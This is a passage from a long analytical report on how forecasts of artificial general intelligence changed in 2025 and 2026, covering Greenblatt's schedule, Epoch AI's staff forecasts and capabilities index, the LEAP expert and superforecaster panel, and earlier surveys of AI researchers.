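| October 2025 | Current abilities | 1.3 times normal |
| March 2026 | Usually finish a day's engineering task | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually finish a two-week task | Almost 3 times |
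| September 2026 | Usually finish a task of many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Automate research engineering | |
| February 2027 | Automate AI research | |
| March 2027 | Reach "powerful AI" | |

METR's trend implied much slower progress, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. Greenblatt considered several reasons why the trend might underestimate progress. AI could speed up its own development, but he calculated that even if engineers worked 10 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could also speed up progress, but he thought large ones in automating programming happened about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself, because AI agents had been almost useless for programming a year and a half earlier and were now decent at it.

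He also thought the last few abilities would take longer than the trend suggests, and that powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering. So even if AI automated all the engineering by the end of 2026, he would still have bet against powerful AI by early 2027.

As of December 2026 the prediction hasn't failed, because early 2027 is still to come. Greenblatt proposed calling it clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of the required kinds of work by the start of July 2027. AI has already done one of Amodei's examples, proving unsolved mathematical theorems. Wiblin's July review included an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

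The schedule allows a rough check on the rest. METR's latest horizon, from November, is about a working week. Greenblatt estimated in spring that horizons on tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would make them about two working days now. The schedule reaches two days in about April 2026. AI has therefore taken 13 months to make six months of scheduled progress. If it continues at about half the scheduled pace, powerful AI will arrive in late 2028.

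By this measure, Anthropic's forecast was too early, but progress so far has also been a little faster than Greenblatt forecast. He had expected AI to reach the table's March 2026 level in December 2026. The calculation uses only one measure, though, and coding is what AI does best, so the other parts of Amodei's definition could take longer.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028 and warned that the company might be quite wrong about it. He gave no probability, and the goal isn't necessarily a median forecast.

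### FutureSearch's comparison

In April 2026 FutureSearch, the company that had contributed estimates to *AI 2027*, collected forecasts from people who had published at least two. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots 15 sources, including Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Amodei, Hassabis, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. It names five that moved later between early 2025 and the beginning of 2026: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, moved earlier during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

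Ajeya Cotra, who is also in the comparison, predicted on 14 January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March she thought this was much too low, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her median for parity in AI research was early 2030, a year before Greenblatt's.

Todd's forecast was less exact than a median date. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, because four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing power per question, and better software for agents. Some readers accused him of repeating company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd concludes that he had been too cautious, because all four were still working and AI had improved faster than the figures he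 gave for a continued trend.

FutureSearch plots everyone's forecasts against one definition, AI that does most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Its confidence intervals are approximate. It also rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four points, so some forecasts marked "late 2025" are from January 2026. The rounding may explain why FutureSearch counts Amodei among those who lengthened their timelines, while Greenblatt found no public sign of a change by autumn 2025.

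Several people on the chart worked on *AI 2027*, so the five sources that lengthened their timelines represent fewer than five independent judgments. Most of the 15 sources are not listed as having changed their forecasts during 2025.

FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change to their forecast. If someone expects to shorten their timelines again next quarter, they already have a reason to do it now. Greenblatt relied on the same rule when treating the missing jump as evidence.

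Forecasters still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another researcher on FutureSearch's chart, gave about 20%, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

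## Epoch AI's researchers and measurements

Until spring 2025, Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI's computing power, spending and performance. Epoch gave no AGI date of its own that year. On 4 September, its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, worked out a default forecast on the group's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. They nearly called it the Epoch model, but dropped the name because their colleagues might not agree with the forecast.

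Epoch AI had come closest to a collective forecast in an older literature review, in which its staff weighted other people's forecasts by how much they trusted them. The weighted median was 2045 for judgment-based forecasts and 2089 for those from explicit models. Epoch AI warned that the weights didn't necessarily reflect the staff's own timelines.

### The staff's forecasts

These are medians unless marked otherwise, with years remaining converted to dates.

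| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ege Erdil | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI could do any job that can be done remotely | About 2055 |
| March 2025 | Matthew Barnett | AI capable enough for 30% annual economic growth | 2035–2040 |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
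| April 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu | Full automation of remote work | About 2040 |
| September 2025 | Edelman | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2035 (90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050) |
| September 2025 | Sevilla | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2034 (mode) |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

(The transcript of the September podcast doesn't label the speakers, so I've attributed those two dates from context.)

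Erdil's 2063 date comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo. By March 2025 he had shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might earn $30–100 billion a year in ten years' time, but he now thought this could happen by 2028 or 2029. A month later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance within ten, without mentioning the earlier figure.

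In their March podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why someone whose forecasts only ever move earlier shouldn't "update all the way" at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. That was reasonable then, but he has since moved his forecast earlier twice more, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss.

Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, interviewed them in April 2025. Erdil expected AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Both dates are sooner than the heading of the interview's first part, "AGI will take another 3 decades", implies.

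Sevilla's forecast is also closer to Erdil's than it looks. Sevilla gave 2034 as the most likely date but said the median could be a decade later, which would put it at about 2044, a year before Erdil's. Comparing "all cognitive tasks by 2034" with "another 3 decades" makes the forecasts seem about twenty years apart.

### Why Erdil expected a long wait

Erdil didn't think any benchmark could show when AI would automate remote work, so he extrapolated revenue. He first estimated what the world pays for work that people can do remotely. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, with a discount because other countries have fewer such jobs, and got roughly $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate,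 it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

He expected growth to slow, though. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. On his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

This assumption makes a large difference. The world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and that spending would have to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. If every doubling takes a year, spending would get there in less than eight years. If the first takes a year and growth then slows by 30% per doubling, it would take about 34 years. With a slowdown of about 22%, it would take 20. Erdil didn't think the exact figure mattered, since any slowdown makes the wait longer than eight years, but raising it from 22% to 30% moves the date from the mid-2040s to the late 2050s.

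He also estimated how much computing power AI would need. If a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, all human brains together perform nearly $10^{25}$. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform $4 \times 10^{21}$, about 1/2,000 of that. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total will reach $10^{26}$ in 20 years.

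But AI already does many tasks with far less computing power than a brain. Erdil's reply relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Humans faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at arithmetic, and computers are billions of times faster at it. They are only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that depends on human abilities that evolved earlier, such as keeping a plan on track.

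By Erdil's own figures, however, AI would pass the total for human brains before the 20 years are up, and the total for remote workers even earlier. The calculation is therefore better evidence against AGI in the next few years than for AGI in 2045 specifically. The method also gives very different dates depending on the comparison. Epoch AI recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in 1999, with a brain estimate ten times higher, and arrived at 2029. Kurzweil required enough hardware to match one brain, rather than enough for the whole economy as Erdil did.

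Third, Erdil disagreed with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI speeds up its own development before it has automated most other work. He thought a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that a huge number of AI researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments. He also argued that many software improvements work only in very large models, so finding them takes more and more computing power. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

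### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu's argument rested on the number of major abilities AI had gained. Over about ten years, it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do mathematics. That is about one large step every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. AI still lacked long-term coherence, the ability to act independently, and full use of images and sound.

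If these are three separate steps, they would take about nine more years. But Besiroglu thought computing power could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before AI took up a sizeable share of world output, which would be enough for only one more step.

Patel objected that once companies had a good language model, they had needed only a little extra training to make it reason, so independent action might be just as easy to add. Besiroglu replied that adding reasoning looked easy only in retrospect, because someone attempting it in 2015 would have had to build the language model first.

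Erdil's favourite example was an experiment in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude's training data contained many guides to the game, so it could explain how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it still wandered around inside for days. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could finish an unfamiliar new game with no guides online, or if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion, though $100 billion wouldn't surprise him much.

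### The shorter forecasts, GATE and AI in 2030

Sevilla and Edelman shared much of this reasoning. They also thought software progress depended on large experiments, so it would slow when growth in computing power slowed. Sevilla based his date on a calculation he called very crude. He estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much computing power as in 2025, an increase he compared to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Some difficult tasks would remain, such as keeping track of a strategic situation, and these might need another hundredfold increase. He expected that increase by about 2034, because building the infrastructure would take longer.

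Edelman added that it wouldn't be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, within five years. Erdil considers such progress weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and he had already accepted in March that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics.

Epoch's economic model, GATE, is not an official forecast either. Epoch announced it on 21 March 2025, with Erdil as first author, according to *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a forum post about the podcast with Barnett. In GATE, computing power determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

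Edelman objected mainly to how GATE models investors. Its simulated investors weigh the possible payoff and can commit enormous sums early, whereas real investors seem to put in roughly ten times AI's current revenue. Edelman also expected each tenfold expansion to take a year longer than the last, so a thousandfold expansion would take six years instead of three.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates trends in the same cautious way and gives no AGI date. If the trends hold, the largest models of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue that triples every year could justify that spending, but the trends could break if investors lose confidence, governments regulate AI tightly, or chips and electricity run short. They could also speed up if AI automates a large part of AI research.

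### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

In autumn 2025, Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Combining them is difficult because models from different years are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the hardest benchmarks of 2026, while the newest models get nearly everything right on those from 2023. Epoch developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work.

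The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and $a_b = 0.1$, a model with an ability of 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. Epoch chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. A model that has taken both an old test and a new one links the two, even if no other model has. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

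One point on this scale doesn't always mean the same amount of ability. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The formula sets the spacing between points, so a faster rise in the index is harder to interpret than a faster rise in a quantity like revenue.

### The speed-up

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024. Epoch connected both speed-ups with the arrival of reasoning models. The estimated speed-up in the index came five months before OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024, but scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the estimated date could easily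 shift.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines fitted each of these best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

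The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The lack of a speed-up may be because companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

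Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the index, while other models gained 6. Reasoning models had improved at a steady rate since September 2024, so progress on the index sped up once and then continued at the new rate. But the rate may have about doubled at Anthropic, according to a November 2026 METR estimate reported by Globaia, which used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models.

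### Faster scores and later dates

Forecasters who lengthened their timelines in summer 2025 couldn't have known about Epoch's finding, which came months later. But Greenblatt already knew that time horizons were growing faster than before, and he lengthened his timelines anyway because he had allowed for a bigger jump.

Another explanation is that a forecaster can accept the scores and doubt what they mean. If AGI requires a score of $C^*$, the best model has $C$ and the best score rises by $v$ points a year, the wait is

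$$\frac{C^* - C}{v}$$

At the end of 2025 the best score was about 155. Suppose a forecaster thought AGI required 200. The wait would be 5.6 years at 8 points a year, or 3 years at 15. But if the forecaster had also seen high-scoring models fail at ordinary office work during the year, they might raise the requirement to 250. At 15 points a year, the wait would then be 6.3 years, longer than the original 5.6 even though progress was almost twice as fast.

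Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest forecasting survey used Erdil and Lifland to show how forecasters can agree about benchmarks but disagree about AGI timelines. Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, treated benchmarks as a rough measure of the distance to AGI and added allowances for what they leave out. Erdil could expect the same scores and still put AGI decades away, because he thought benchmarks measured the wrong abilities. Faster benchmark progress therefore gives Lifland a reason to shorten his timeline, while Erdil would want to see faster progress in revenue.

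The models of 2025 support Erdil on one point. GPT-5 disappointed many forecasters but landed almost exactly on the index's trend line. Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced programmers that they could hand over whole projects, scored 149.97, slightly below GPT-5 and about four points below the line. Anyone who followed only the index would have missed the release that most changed people's minds. METR's measure distinguished the two models better, with Opus 4.5's time horizon about twice GPT-5's.

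Erdil, who trusted revenue more than any other measure, expected its growth to slow, but the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold during 2025, to $30 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach the $200 billion that Wiblin projected for the end of 2026, they will be at only 1% of Erdil's threshold for automating remote work. If revenue then doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in less than seven years.

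## Expert panels and superforecasters

Most of the forecasters described so far volunteered their AGI dates by joining a website, trading in a market or publishing under their own name. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, instead picks its forecasters and pays them. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI roughly once a month.

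The LEAP panel first gave an AGI date in spring 2026, when the expert median was 2050, so its forecasts can't show whether experts' dates moved within 2025 or between 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is that answers to a repeated question about how important AI will be by 2040 rose slightly.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They include 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers. About 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions.

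A superforecaster is someone with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, mostly about world politics. Most of the superforecasters on the panel finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year.

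By repeating its questions, the institute can compare each person's new answer with their old one, which avoids the problem that newcomers cause on Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But the number of experts completing the survey fell by about a fifth between the first wave and the second, and this comparison covers only those who stayed.

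### What the panel forecast in 2025

The question closest to AGI in the first wave, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel, run a film studio like a highly competent chief executive and fix the plumbing in any home. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, a 28% chance.

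*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that those figures aren't really probabilities, because the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 20% for "rapid". The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood. Some respondents probably misread the long question and gave probabilities anyway, so it's hard to know what the 23% measures.

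According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second wave of questions, which was about science, between 18 August and 15 September. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of them by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Optimists cited Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving one, while pessimists noted that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

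The third wave covered the use of AI. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December and covered AI research. Experts forecast programming scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres.

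The panel answered questions throughout the months when Metaculus forecasters and others were lengthening their timelines, but the institute didn't repeat a question until 2026.

### The 2026 AGI forecast

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

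- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did these jobs in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in the same post instead compares AI with "top human performance", which would be harder to beat.)

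The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80% puts it back in:

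| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between the last two rows puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different experts, but 2057 is a fairer comparison with a Metaculus median than 2050 is.

The institute's post doesn't include an AGI date for the public. When asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's benchmark, the public gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, so the public's AGI date would probably be later too.

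The experts' METR forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies one doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so the forecast of eight hours in 2030 implies that the pace would slow abruptly to one doubling every two and a half years or longer. Some experts may expect a sharp slowdown, while others may not have compared their two answers. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

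### The repeated question

The institute also repeated a question from the first wave, which used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists assigned a probability to each level for AI's impact by 2040, and these are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

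| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover 264 people, about two thirds of those who had completed any of the first three surveys. Because they are the same people, newcomers can't have caused the rise. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one. The rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

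The only two readings are nine months apart, so they don't show when panellists changed their minds. If panellists became more pessimistic in autumn 2025 and then more optimistic after Claude Opus 4.5, as forecasters elsewhere did, the readings would show only the net change. Also, the question is about impact, so a panellist could raise their answer because companies were adopting AI quickly, without expecting AGI any sooner.

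Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. In the first three waves they had expected slightly less progress overall, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates for AGI and for METR's eight-hour milestone. They also gave the earliest date, 2028, for AI to beat superforecasters' own score on a forecasting benchmark. An early date doesn't always mean the forecaster is impressed by AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some who thought the benchmark favoured AI, because many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, and because one of the many AI entries might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the milestone, but these objections come from the survey responses.

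### Earlier surveys and their wording

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much a date can depend on the wording. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two very different medians:

| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
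|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible. Perhaps they thought of things AI already does when they read "tasks", and of everything a nurse or a manager deals with in a week when they read "occupations".

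Both dates were earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Forecasts have not moved steadily earlier over the decades, although the review of the field describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. A poll from 2012–13 already gave about even odds by mid-century, and surveys between 2016 and 2019 gave later medians of 2060 to 2068.

LEAP's median of 2050 is the newest of these expert forecasts. It doesn't show that researchers have lengthened their timelines since 2023, because the respondents, definition and condition are all different. Murphy and colleagues note that two other surveys of AI researchers and experts published in 2025, one from the Pew Research Center, didn't collect forecasts.

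Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute had also asked superforecasters about AGI in a four-month tournament in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives their median for "advanced AI" as 2060. The median for the tournament's experts, most of whom didn't specialise in AI, was 2046.

The wording of the question also affected superforecasters' answers. After the tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). The two extra years can hardly explain a gap of 12 percentage points.

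Another tournament question, which asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, is roughly comparable to LEAP's because it also depended on human recognition. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that this would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that their own panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, with half of that probability, about 40%, falling before 2047. The chance by mid-century had roughly doubled, while the chance by 2100 had barely changed. The definitions and participants differ, but this suggests that superforecasters now expect AGI considerably sooner than they did in 2022.

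### Why the dates are later than on Metaculus

On 20 June 2026, the median forecast on the strong Metaculus question was February 2033. LEAP's expert median is 17 years later, or about 24 years later including the 20% chance of no agreement.

LEAP's definition is stricter than Metaculus's in most respects. It doesn't require a robot, which should make its date earlier, but the AI has to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, while Metaculus requires a few demonstrations. A single difficult occupation would delay AGI under LEAP's definition. If AI had an independent 95% chance of mastering each of 20 groups of occupations by some date, it would have only a 36% chance of mastering them all. The actual effect is smaller because progress in one occupation would usually help with others.

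More than half of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2035 should therefore add the time needed to convince the typical panellist. Some panellists will be hard to convince. One wrote in 2025 that the "rapid progress scenario is unhinged". Agreement could take years, judging by the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI.

But these differences probably don't explain most of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, "advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and learn an Atari game. Hadshar judged this to be harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the strong one. The Metaculus medians for those questions were then 2028 and 2040, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably have put advanced AI in between. The experts' forecast of 2046 was at least six years later and the superforecasters'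 forecast of 2060 at least twenty, even though the tournament's definition didn't require a panel to agree.

Forecasts therefore seem to depend heavily on who answers. People who keep returning to an AGI question on Metaculus are likely to find AGI more plausible than the average economist or superforecaster does. LEAP's respondents were partly self-selected too. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of the first wave's respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these imbalances hardly changed the results of the first three waves, although weighting can't account for unmeasured differences.

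LEAP's wording may also encourage late answers. The question mentions 2100, which could draw people towards later years, and its definition refers to occupations, as did the AI Impacts question that had a median answer of 2116. The institute could measure the effect of referring to occupations by giving half the panel a version about tasks, and it has said it plans to experiment with question wording.

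## Which evidence moved the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's two sets of answers, nine months apart, can't show what changed its panellists' minds. Most other forecasters changed their forecasts in several steps, and some gave a reason for each change. The five common explanations for the movements of 2025 differ on when forecasts should have moved and what reasons forecasters should have given.

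| Explanation | When forecasts should have moved | Reasons forecasters should have given |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models brought large gains | Earlier, between September 2024 and early 2025, especially after the o3 announcement | The benchmark scores of o1 and o3 |
| AI agents disappointed people | Later, from spring 2025, then earlier once Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November | Experience of giving agents real work |
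| New time-horizon data | In either direction, but only after METR's first paper in March 2025 | METR's measurements compared with what they had expected |
| Further gains looked too expensive | Later, mostly from October 2025, when the main public estimates appeared | The price of longer thinking or of more reinforcement learning |
| Forecasters changed their own models | Whenever someone finished or corrected a model | Bugs, new inputs and new model structures |

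### What the forecasters said

The next table compares these predictions with the main cases. The reasons for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's changes in 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's own record. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave no date, but the table includes him because he wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that his findings lengthen timelines.

| Forecaster | Date | Direction | Reason given |
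|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | December 2024 | Earlier | An early version of his model; AI's scores on research engineering |
| Metaculus, strong question | December 2024 to February 2025 | Earlier | None |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | Later | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Earlier | The finished models |
| Lifland | July 2025 | Later | Corrections to the model; METR's trial with programmers |
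| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Later | No large jump in AI's abilities |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | Later | Greenblatt's analysis |
| Metaculus, strong question | Between February and October 2025 | Later | None |
| Manifold, AGI before 2029 | Between April and autumn 2025 | Later | Fading hype, according to one trader |
| Ord | October 2025 | Later | Poor returns on reinforcement learning |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | Later | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
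| Lifland | November 2025 | Later | Early results from a new model |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | Earlier | New METR data; better coding agents |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Earlier | New models beat his expectations; very large software projects |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Earlier | Mainly useful agents, revenue and cheaper inference |

Excitement over reasoning models explains the Metaculus crowd's behaviour well. Its median date moved 21 months earlier in the two months after OpenAI announced o3. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's scores were far better than people had anticipated, and that the eventual release was underwhelming by comparison. But Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date that same February, so even the first half of the year's swing, toward earlier dates, wasn't universal.

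Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt lengthened their timelines a combined six times in 2025. Three of those changes came mainly from modelling and three from the pace of AI progress. Modelling can't explain much of the movement in forecasts outside the AI Futures Project, because most Metaculus forecasters presumably have no model to correct. Some may have copied the group's dates, however.

It is harder to judge how much disappointment with agents moved the forecasts. Lifland cited the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the Manifold trader's comment is consistent with that explanation. Patel and Karpathy also complained about agents, but neither gave an earlier date to compare. If disappointment had been the main cause on Metaculus, the strong median should have recovered soon after programmers changed their minds about agents in December 2025. It moved 14 months earlier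 between January and March 2026, but by June it had slipped five months, to February 2033. Most of the recovery came after June, when the median moved almost three years earlier, to April 2030.

No named forecaster gave the price of longer thinking as the reason for any of the six changes, four of which came before October. Greenblatt mentioned in August that reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns, but only as one way that progress could slow further. But costs play a large part in the most detailed account of what happened in 2025.

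### Wiblin's account of 2025

In January 2026, Wiblin gave two main technical reasons for the longer timelines. The first was that the gains from reasoning models hadn't spread beyond the kinds of problems they were trained on. AI companies had trained these models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Many people hoped the models would also get better at messier work, just as training earlier models to follow instructions had helped with nearly everything users asked for. But the reasoning models of 2025 still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their timelines, because it ruled out one way AI might have improved very suddenly.

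The second reason was inference scaling, which means getting better answers by using more computing power on each question. Wiblin attributed more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to spend 10 or 100 minutes on every ordinary question. Expanding reinforcement learning also looked likely to take a lot of computing power, because a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right.

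Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation. AI companies had repeatedly scaled up one method until returns fell and then found another, and they might do so again.

### How much came from longer thinking

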